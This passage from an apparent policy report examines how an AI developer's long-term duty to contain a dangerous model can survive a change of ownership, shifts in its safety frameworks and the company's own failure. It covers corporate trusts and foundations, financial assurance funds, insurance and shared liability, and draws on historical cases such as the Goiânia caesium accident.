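Most of the terms in clauses 8 to 12 need a statute that Congress hasn't passed. Until it does, a company that wants its safety promises to survive a change of owner has to build the protection into its own legal structure, preferably before anyone offers to buy it. DeepMind, a British AI company, tried to do this after Google bought it in 2014. Google had agreed at the time of the sale to set up an ethics board, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one.

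### Five devices and who controls them

| Device | What it does | Who can enforce it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter purpose | States an aim other than profit in the company's founding document | Shareholders | The board and a majority of the voting shares |
| Public benefit corporation status | Makes directors balance profit against a public purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board and a majority of the voting shares |
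| Special voting shares | Give one holder extra votes or a veto | The holder | The holder, or an expiry rule in the charter |
| Outside trust | Lets trustees elect some of the directors | The trustees and anyone the trust agreement names | Whoever can amend the trust agreement |
| Controlling foundation | Lets a charity elect the directors | The charity's board and the state attorney general | The charity's board, if the attorney general doesn't object |

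A purpose written into a company's charter has more force than a slogan. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the motto wasn't legally binding.

Public benefit corporation status goes further, because it changes what directors may consider when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, cites Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the company seemed to be worth. Gadinis thinks the directors would therefore have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. The board of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern.

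A company can give up its public benefit status fairly easily. In Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, this takes the approval of the board and the holders of a majority of the voting shares. The state required a two-thirds vote until 2020. Only shareholders, not the people an unsafe model might harm, can sue under Delaware's public benefit law to enforce the balance between profit and public benefit. In a listed company, shareholders must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's share price in November 2026, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares, so a pension fund could easily qualify. The fund would then have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, failed to inform themselves or made a choice that no sensible person would approve.

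The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's shows how a stronger safeguard can fail after a sale. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to protect its social mission, and that board chose its own successors. The board still had its legal powers in 2022, but Unilever controlled the assets and sold the Israeli part of the business to a local company over the board's objections. The board sued, but a federal judge refused to block the sale because the board hadn't shown irreparable harm, and the two sides later settled.

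### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has combined four of the five devices. It is a public benefit corporation, its charter says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and it has special voting shares and an outside trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that benefit-corporation status alone isn't enough, because it allows directors to consider the public without making them answerable to it. The Trust is meant to supply that accountability by electing directors.

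#### Who the trustees are and what they control

The Trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. The founders helped select the first five trustees, but by October 2026 only one, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving. The other three trustees at that time were Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. At that rate of turnover, a 50-year duty would pass through many sets of trustees, each chosen by the last.

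The trustees vote a single Class T share that pays them nothing and has no expiry date. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its share sale, the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors. But Ortutay reports that the Trust directly elects only three of the seven directors, while shareholders elect another three. The Trust also nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

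The Trust's majority therefore depends partly on the founders. If the two sides can't agree on a seventh director, the board is left with three directors from each. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing. A similar rule today would favour the founders whenever the seventh seat was empty. This could plausibly happen, because one of the Trust's seats became vacant in May 2026 and was still vacant in early October.

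The Trust does limit what the founders can do. In Delaware, a board has to propose a charter change before shareholders vote on it, so the founders can't rewrite the company's purpose with only their three directors. The Trust's directors can also vote against a merger. But the trustees don't decide whether to release a model or where to store its weights. The charter that loops examined required the company to warn the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. This notice gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elected, but the company doesn't need their consent.

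#### What changed with the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the company's leaders had never had extra voting power. They now have a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote however many shares the company issues. A hostile buyer who acquired every ordinary share would have 49.9% of that vote and could not elect any directors while the founders stayed united.

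That protection weakens if the founders fall out or leave. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes split the same way as the ordinary shares' votes. A buyer with most of the ordinary shares would then win the vote. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving every year, that would happen after about 22 years on average, less than half the term of the example developer's duties.

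The listing also changed who can abolish the Trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a failsafe that let a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this power could make the Trust meaningless, since Anthropic had not published how large the supermajority had to be. Under the new terms, all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders must agree to dissolve the Trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

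Outside investors can therefore no longer abolish the Trust by themselves, and any one founder can save it, but the trustees still cannot veto its abolition. If the founders' 50.1% counted towards the majority, the seven of them could dissolve the Trust without anyone else. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing much the same way. Both readings suggest that the founders need the employees' support. Employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so many of them would lose money if a profitable model were delayed for long.

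#### Whether the structure leaves too much discretion

Anthropic argues that somebody has to weigh the public benefit against commercial interests, and that the Trust gives much of this job to people who don't profit from the decision. In the filing, the company wrote that it had designed the arrangements to minimise the trustees' exposure to its financial performance. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing AI systems, and not to bend to business or political pressure. A failsafe is also sensible because the Trust is untested. If nobody could change it, incompetent trustees would remain in control of a very powerful company.

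The critics mostly object that the filing sets no standard the company could fail to meet. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley may not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas says he has seen no explicit rule leaving decisions about releasing a dangerous model to the board. He calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but that its members are better suited to overseeing good governance than AI safety.

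The critics are right about the wording. A board could release a model early, delay it or stop developing it, and plausibly defend each choice as balancing the interests in the charter. The Trust helps by making it more likely that somebody without shares will influence the choice, but it doesn't turn any particular safety promise into a duty. Amodei's promise on listing day has even less legal force, because he made it in a speech and it appears in neither the charter nor the Trust's powers.

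### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept in 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. On paper this was a strong version of the controlling foundation, because the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, which shows that directors can lose their seats for using a power they legally hold. The episode isn't an example of a safety objection being overruled, because according to a later independent review, the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety.

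OpenAI later proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would have lost control of the business. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, OpenAI needed those of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it was based, not to object. It abandoned the plan in May 2025. That October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls.

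The foundation owns only 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors. The attorneys general also attached several conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee belongs to the foundation rather than the business. It can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
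- The chair of that committee, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the board of the business.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is much stronger than ordinary benefit-corporation law, under which directors balance safety against profit. The second establishes who can stop a release at OpenAI, a question Frazier raises. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive or a deputy still normally makes the decision, on the advice of an internal safety group. The committee can stop a release only if it chooses to intervene.

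It is hard to judge whether it would. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, where, she says, it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's original trustees, who attends the business's board meetings but can't vote.

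The terms could also change. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement so that it could sell shares to the public at a good price. The attorneys general could agree, and their successors may care less about the matter. But OpenAI would still have to ask an official who owns none of its shares.

### How safety frameworks have changed

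The trust and the foundation protect whoever makes the decisions. Most of the safety promises are in separate documents called frontier safety frameworks, where a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Companies often revise these frameworks. The early versions shared a promise to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards were ready. The table follows that promise through successive versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

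| Version | What the company promises if safeguards aren't ready | What it may do if a rival goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training of more powerful models | Loosen the limits only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Restrict the model, and pause training if necessary | Lower its safeguards, while publicly acknowledging the overall risk |
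| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay if it leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant | Continue, while publishing regular reports on the risks |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Not release a model whose remaining risk is above "medium" | No exception stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not release a highly capable model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Adjust its requirements, after confirming that the danger has changed and saying so publicly |

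Both companies' first versions made the promise depend almost entirely on the developer's own model, and their later versions made it depend on competitors as well. OpenAI retained more of the original promise, because it also committed to not adding meaningfully to the overall risk and to keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The companies have a serious argument for weakening their safety commitments. If a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one sets the pace, and the world may be no safer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said of the 2026 revision that stopping training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and thought that a single company might be unable to meet some of the strictest security requirements.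 The revision added published risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. A promise the company can keep may also be more useful than a stronger one it would abandon under pressure.

Competition was foreseeable when the companies made these promises, which were largely meant to limit its effects. A commitment that a company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome is closer to a statement of present intentions. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six systems for governing AI, from courtroom risk scores to the EU's AI Act, and rates AI companies' voluntary commitments weakest in institutional design. This is one analyst's rating of six cases, but Rost includes the commitments because they are the rules that apply in practice to the most capable systems, and that reason is hard to dispute.

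Anthropic's safeguards against hasty revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy were modest. The policy's first two versions required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Consultation lets the trustees object to a change but not block it, and the 2026 revision went ahead with the Trust in place.

California's frontier AI law has made frameworks somewhat more binding since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

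### Who outside the company must agree

One way to judge these devices is to ask who outside the company must agree before anyone can weaken them. That outsider should have no stake in the company's profits and should have the power to refuse, not just a right to receive notice or give advice.

| Change | Who must agree | Does a disinterested outsider have a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary benefit corporation gives up its status | The board and a majority of the voting shares | No |
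| Anthropic weakens its safety framework | The board, after consulting the Trust | No |
| Anthropic dissolves the Trust | All seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders | No |
| OpenAI weakens its safety framework | OpenAI | No, though the foundation's committee can still halt a release |
| OpenAI ends the foundation's power to choose directors | The foundation and California's attorney general | Yes |

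By this test OpenAI's structure is better protected than Anthropic's, which is surprising given the two companies' reputations. The difference arises mainly because charity law required OpenAI to satisfy two states before it could restructure its charitable assets, while Anthropic had no such obligation and designed its own constraints. The test measures only how hard a safeguard is to remove, though, and determined trustees at Anthropic might well do more for safety than a passive committee at OpenAI that nobody can abolish.

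An outside veto can also preserve mistakes. The veto should therefore cover only changes that weaken a commitment, but people will disagree about which changes those are. Anthropic's 2026 revision dropped a promise to pause and added new reports. A company could present such a revision as an improvement overall, so the veto has to apply to each promise separately.

The example developer could accept a further term as a condition of its licence:

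> 13. The Company may not weaken any promise that protects this duty, or the powers of any body that oversees it, without the Regulator's written consent. This applies to each promise separately, even if the Company adds a new one. Notice, consultation or silence does not count as consent. If the Company and the Regulator disagree about whether a change weakens a promise, the old wording applies until a court decides.

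Suppose a rival buys all of the developer's voting shares in year ten. If the developer has only its benefit-corporation status, the rival can replace the board and vote to drop the status within weeks. If the developer also has a trust that shareholders can dissolve, the rival needs one more vote. Under clause 13, the rival has to persuade a regulator that gains nothing from the sale. That regulator may have changed by then, but the rival can't change it by buying shares.

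## Setting aside money that outlasts the company

Clause 13 stops a new owner from weakening the duty, but someone still has to pay the inspector in year 40. Ranking safety duties ahead of other creditors' claims helps only if the company has property left to sell. A regulator can do better by collecting the money, or a third party's guarantee of it, while the company still has money. Environmental regulators call this financial assurance.

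### Six forms of financial assurance

| Instrument | Who pays if the company fails | How the promise can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust fund | A trustee, from money the company has already handed over | The fund is too small, or the trustee invests it badly |
| Surety bond | A surety company, up to a fixed sum | The surety fails, or the sum is too low |
| Letter of credit | A bank, up to a fixed sum | The bank fails, or the letter expires |
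| Insurance | An insurer, if the policy covers the event | The policy lapses or excludes the event |
| Parent guarantee | The parent company | The parent fails along with its subsidiary |
| Self-bond | Nobody | The company's own promise fails when the company does |

Money leaves the company for good only when it goes into a trust fund. Bonds and letters of credit cost less at first, because the company pays a yearly fee instead of the full sum, but the bank or surety can decline to renew them when the company looks weak. American rules for hazardous waste sites guard against this by requiring a bank to give 120 days' notice if it doesn't want to renew a letter of credit. If the company hasn't arranged a replacement within 90 days, the regulator draws on the letter and puts the money in a trust.

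Insurance is a poor fit for the example developer's monitoring bill, because insurers cover events that may not happen and this bill arrives every year. A self-bond provides hardly any assurance, because the company only has to pass a test of its financial health and promise to pay.

The regulator also has to demand the money. The Superfund law of 1980 told EPA to make businesses that handle hazardous substances show they could pay for a cleanup. EPA had still not done this by 2005, citing other priorities and a lack of funds, according to GAO findings that Stephenson (2006) summarised for the Senate in *Superfund*. EPA had also done little to check the assurances that companies had promised in individual cleanup agreements. More than 231,000 American businesses filed for bankruptcy between 1998 and 2003, and the Justice Department pursued 136 bankruptcy cases for EPA in those years. Nobody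 collected the information needed to tell how many of the other bankrupt businesses owed a cleanup. EPA finally proposed a rule for metal mines in January 2017 and dropped it that December.

### How large the fund has to be

A fund that has to pay forever can spend only what it earns. If *c* is the annual cost and *r* is the real return, meaning the return after inflation, the fund has to start at *c*/*r*. For a fixed number of years *n*, it can also spend its capital, so it needs less:

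fund = *c* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

The table applies both formulas to the example developer's $20 million a year, with each payment at the end of the year.

| Real return | To pay forever | To pay for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 billion | $784 million |
| 2% | $1 billion | $628 million |
| 4% | $500 million | $430 million |

A fund can run out early if it earns less than expected. A perpetual fund given $500 million on the assumption of a 4% return would be empty after about 35 years if it earned 2%. A $628 million fund meant to last 50 years at 2% would be empty after about 38 years if it earned 1%. Both would run out long after the people who chose the amounts had retired.

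Yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which seem the natural investment, also change. Ten-year US bonds of this kind yielded about −1% in 2021 and more than 2% in 2023. The US Treasury sells them with terms of up to 30 years, so a 50-year fund would have to reinvest at whatever rate the market then offers. Shares have earned more over long periods, but with a greater risk of large early losses. If the fund lost 30% of its $628 million in the first year and earned 2% a year after that, it would run out of money before year 30.

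Costs can also rise faster than inflation. If specialist inspectors' pay grew 1% a year faster than inflation, a 50-year fund earning 2% would need $778 million, nearly as much as a fund earning 1% whose costs rose only with inflation. It is therefore prudent to assume a 1% return when deciding how much to set aside.

### Uranium tailings, coal mines and mine water

American uranium mills leave behind large piles of radioactive sand, called tailings. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ends a mill's licence, the operator must pay for the site's long-term care, and a government, usually the federal one, takes over the land. The minimum charge is $250,000 in 1978 dollars, which the Commission adjusts for inflation. At an assumed real return of 1%, this provides $2,500 a year in 1978 dollars, or about $12,500 today, enough for little more than an annual visit and a report.

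The calculation is cautious, but the federal share of the money goes into the general treasury. No separate fund exists to earn the 1%, and Congress must approve money for the inspections each year, so later politicians could refuse to fund them even though the polluter has paid.

The US coal industry shows the risk of accepting a company's promise instead of money. A 1977 law requires mining companies to provide a bond before they dig, to cover the cost of restoring the land. But it lets states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay, if the company passes a financial test. Three of the largest coal companies went bankrupt within nine months: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy that April. Together they had more than $2 billion in self-bonds.

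Wyoming had told Alpha in May 2015 that it no longer passed the test, and gave it 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the deadline. The state settled for a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of the total, and took a similar share from Arch. It had little choice, since insisting on the full amount might have closed the mines and left the state responsible for the land. Taxpayers escaped most of the cost because the mines were still worth running, so the businesses reorganised and other backers replaced the self-bonds. A locked model earns nothing, so a bankrupt AI company's creditors would have no such reason to keep the duty funded.

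Germany's scheme is the closest to what an AI control would need. Coal mining lowered the ground across much of the Ruhr, and parts of the region would flood if the pumps stopped, so they have to run forever. In 2007 the federal government, two states and the mining company RAG agreed to create a foundation to fund this work. It received RAG's profitable non-mining business, now the chemical company Evonik. The last German hard-coal mine closed in December 2018, and the foundation began paying for the permanent duties in 2019.

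Planners had expected these to cost about €220 million a year, but they now cost nearly €300 million. The foundation's assets were worth roughly €17 billion in the early 2020s, so it has to spend under 2% of them a year. The two states and the federal government have agreed to pay if the money runs out. The weak point is that a large part of the assets is still in Evonik shares, which have fallen well below their 2013 listing price. The foundation has been selling them gradually to invest elsewhere. An AI developer that filled its trust with its own shares would have a worse problem, since the shares would collapse just as the trust had to take over.

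### When the harm costs more than the company owns

Each of these schemes pays for work whose yearly cost can be estimated. A stolen model could cause damage far greater than those costs, and the company could pay compensation only up to what it has. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Victims may not be fully compensated, and the company has less reason to be careful.

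Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and its model could cause $100 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $300 million would lower the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. That would save society $1 billion on average, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But the company can't lose more than $20 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $200 million on average, and the company would be better off not buying it.

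*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025), drawing on earlier economists, notes that even a company likely to go bankrupt may spend freely on safety, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. This effect weakens as the disaster becomes less likely, so it offers little reassurance here. Evidence from Texas suggests that requiring companies to have cover can help. After the state made oil and gas producers provide bonds, some of the smallest left the industry and environmental damage fell.

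Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout tests them against a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it, OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money if investors stayed calm, and smaller start-ups could not have paid. Anthropic is now worth far more and could probably raise $20 billion. But much larger losses are possible. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

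Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance had already failed to fully cover a smaller claim, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

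Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which would make companies pay more than the damage they cause in smaller cases, while they can still afford to. But a court can award punitive damages only after something has gone wrong, and the first visible failure may be a successful theft of weights. The other proposals try to make companies pay earlier or to spread the cost over more companies.

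### Whether insurance would make developers safer

Compulsory insurance would turn a possible future loss into a premium that the company pays every year. If the insurer charges careful companies less, a company can save money by being safer. But insurance also weakens the motive for care, because the insurer pays for the losses, and economists disagree about which effect is usually larger.

Trout's review of past cases suggests that insurance reduces harm under fairly demanding conditions. The insurer has to see how careful its customer is and set the price accordingly. Liability has to be clear and strict, or hiring lawyers may be cheaper than preventing accidents. Policies should be large, so that an insurer can't afford to wait for claims before working out the right price. Insurers that specialise in one industry tend to do better, especially mutuals, which their customers own. The law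 must also make the company liable in the first place, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group whose draft report had suggested that insurance might be enough by itself.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that catastrophic AI risk doesn't meet these conditions. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, where insurers have tried for more than two decades to make their customers safer and mostly failed. Companies hid attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. Insurers judged customers' security mainly by questionnaire and set most prices by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its defences often saved nothing. Some insurers supplied lawyers who kept the findings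 of investigations out of writing in case of a lawsuit. With AI, people also disagree about which safeguards work, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk lacks a record of past losses. Insurers can test an AI system cheaply, which they can't do with a reactor meltdown. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic protections. Nuclear insurers had very little data, but by the 1970s they put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor per year. That turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, although it didn't pay for the research.

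The nuclear example is impressive, but reactors changed slowly enough for an inspector to learn the design, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. A locked model is the exception because it stays the same for 50 years, so an insurer could learn how a company guards the file. The insurer would have more trouble assessing potential thieves, and Trout concedes that insurers struggle with deliberate crime.

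Long delays are a bigger difficulty, and Trout (2025) explains why insurers handle them badly. The standard example is asbestos. Workers breathed the fibres in the 1950s and 1960s, but large numbers of claims came decades later. By then a higher premium could no longer change anyone's behaviour, and some of the insured companies no longer existed. Many policies now cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, which protects the insurer but leaves later claims uncovered if the company stops paying premiums. An underwriter may also charge too little for a distant risk and leave the loss to a successor. Insuring a 50-year duty raises all of these problems.

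Insurers may not sell this cover anyway. Trout expects nearly all existing policies to exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and the harm in clause 1 is an attack on power and water plants. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in July that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks more widely. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a market. Trout's industry contacts suggested premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost the example developer $30 million to $50 million a year, which is more than its outside monitoring costs. Insurers would probably refuse to provide more than $500 million.

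Trout wants the law to create the missing market by requiring a few leading developers to hold at least $2 billion of insurance cover for named catastrophes, ideally from a mutual that they own together. If they didn't form one, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly. The developers could not use a captive, an insurance company that insures only its own parent, which would amount to a self-bond. This is a sensible design for compensating victims, and a mutual might well improve security across the industry, but it doesn't pay for an inspector in year 40.

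### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should pay the rest. A formula would set each company's share according to its riskiness, using measures such as training compute, model size and revenue from AI. The others would normally pay nothing until the responsible company had used up its own money, to stop companies relying on their rivals to pay.

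The pool would give competitors a reason to watch each other. They understand the technology better than a regulator does, and they might share safety tools that they now have little reason to give away. The pool could also outlive any of its members, as long as new companies joined.

American nuclear operators already pool the cost of large accidents. If an accident costs more than the $500 million or so that a plant's own insurance covers, every operator contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The law also caps liability at about that level. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident could do. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion.

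Shared liability has two weaknesses over 50 years. Companies in the same industry tend to get into trouble together, as the coal companies did, and an AI catastrophe could wipe out much of every developer's value just when they had to pay for the damage. And there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so each would owe a large share. Friedman's formula would also miss some containment risks, because a company that has stopped training and earns no revenue would look safe by most of those measures, even if it still held a dangerous model whose containment was failing.

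### A fund for the example developer

The example developer's best choice is a prepaid trust fund, with separate liability cover if the law requires it. The fund should start at $784 million, based on the 1% return used in the uranium rule. That is a lot of money to lock away, but if the fund earns 2% instead, about $420 million in today's money will be left after 50 years.

The regulator might allow the company to spread its payments into the fund over ten years. At the hazard rate for listed companies, the company has a 44% chance of disappearing by then, so a bank's letter of credit should cover whatever it still owes. The $20 million pays only for outside checks. Once the company has gone, somebody has to pay the guards as well, and every extra $5 million a year in spending means the fund must be $196 million larger.

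The licence could include three more terms:

> 14. Before the duty starts, the Company must pay into a trust the sum the Regulator sets, which must be at least $784 million. The Trustee may spend it only on guarding, inspecting or destroying the weights and on checking the Company's reports. The Trustee must not invest in the Company or in any other AI developer.
> 15. Every three years the Trustee must publish the value of the fund and the expected cost of the remaining years. The Company must make up any shortfall within 90 days.
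> 16. The Trustee may return money to the Company only after the Regulator confirms in writing that the duties have ended.

In the year-ten liquidation, the regulator received $80 million as an ordinary creditor, enough for four years. With this fund in place, the trust would still hold at least $650 million at that point if its investments had earned 1%. That would be enough for all 40 remaining years, and the company's lenders generally couldn't claim it.

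The refund in clause 16 gives the company a reason to destroy a model it no longer needs, which is usually the safest outcome. But it also gives the company's creditors a reason to argue that the danger has passed, since they might claim the refund. The regulator gains nothing either way, so it should decide whether the danger has passed.

Even a fully funded trust can't confine a model by itself. American electricity customers paid for decades into a federal fund for a nuclear waste repository that still doesn't exist. The fund now holds more than $40 billion, although the government stopped collecting the fee in 2014 after a court ruled against it. Germany's foundation has done better partly because the mining company, RAG, survived as an engineering business. Its staff still run the pumps, and the foundation pays them.

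The trust should also pay the example developer's Custodian a yearly retainer from the start, on condition that it always employs people who could take over the machines within a week. If the Custodian first hears from the trustee in year 30, it will have money but may have nobody who understands the old storage system or knows how to move the weights safely.

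## Keeping the records and the inspections going

A duty backed by law and a full trust fund can still fail because nobody remembers it. By year 30, the example developer's fund should still hold about $360 million in today's money if it has earned 1% a year, and the Regulator may still have every power in the licence. But if the people who knew about Model M have retired and their successors never read the file, nobody will send an inspector or ask the fund to pay for one.

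Safety duties need specific safeguards against being forgotten, because the other safeguards work only if someone knows the duties exist. An unpaid creditor complains, and a regulator that finds a violation can go to court, but people can't report that a duty has lapsed if they have never heard of it.

### The caesium source in Goiânia

In 1971 Brazil's nuclear regulator let a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia import a strong source of radioactive caesium. The licence made a physicist and a physician jointly responsible for the source. They had to tell the regulator about any significant change to the equipment or the building.

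Around the end of 1985 the clinic moved out of its building. According to *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), the International Atomic Energy Agency's official account, a new partnership took one treatment machine to other premises. The machine containing the caesium stayed behind, and nobody told the regulator. People disputed who owned the contents of the old clinic. Demolition crews knocked down most of the building but left the treatment rooms standing, derelict and unsecured.

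On 13 September 1987 two people removed the source, hoping to sell it as scrap. A junkyard owner bought the remains and noticed that the material glowed blue in the dark. Several families took home fragments the size of rice grains. More than two weeks passed before a physicist measured the radiation, according to the IAEA's *Radiation sources*. Four people died and 28 suffered radiation burns. Officials checked about 112,000 people, found 249 contaminated, and had to demolish seven houses.

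The regulator had a record of the source, but it went out of date when the clinic moved, and the regulator relied on the departing licence-holders to correct it. An inspection might have caught the error, but Brazil had given the job of inspecting medical facilities to its health ministry in 1975 and then to the states in 1976. Some states inspected more thoroughly than others.

The IAEA insisted that no failure by a regulator reduces the licence-holder's responsibility. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but a regulator can't rely on licence-holders to send a notice once they have stopped paying attention. A safer rule would require the licence-holder to confirm every year that the source is still at its recorded location, and require the regulator to visit if no confirmation arrives.

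The two people who took the source didn't know what it was, and the IAEA recommended warning signs that the general public would recognise. But for model weights, a label that describes the danger also helps a thief identify which drive to steal. The notice that clause 4 requires could carry instructions to leave the machine alone and call the Regulator, quoting file 26-014, without explaining what the model can do.

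### Smallpox in a shared cold room

On 1 July 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist clearing out a cold room before a laboratory move found 12 cardboard boxes that belonged to somebody else. They held 327 glass vials, six of them labelled as forms of the smallpox virus. Tests on those six found live virus, according to CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review*. The World Health Organization had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, were supposed to hold the virus.

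FDA (2016) concluded from the labels that the vials dated from about 1946 to 1964. The building was built in 1968 on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, which ran the division that worked there. In 1972 the government transferred that division to FDA, but its staff stayed in the building. Nobody has established who put the vials in the cold room, or when.

FDA had good opportunities to find them in 1980, when the remaining smallpox stocks were being consolidated, and in 2003, when a federal programme for controlling dangerous pathogens began. It did not make a complete inventory of its laboratories either time. Several laboratories shared the cold room, and no single person was responsible for everything in it. Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*, which presents the findings of an expert panel appointed by NIH, also blames unclear responsibilities between NIH, which owned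 the building, and FDA, which leased it.

The vials harmed nobody, but the scientist found them only because of an office move. The NIH official responsible for dangerous pathogens didn't hear about them until about five hours later. A senior FDA manager then carried the box to another building alone, which FDA later acknowledged did not follow the guidelines for packing and moving such material. When an organisation forgets that it has a hazard, its staff are also unlikely to know the emergency procedure.

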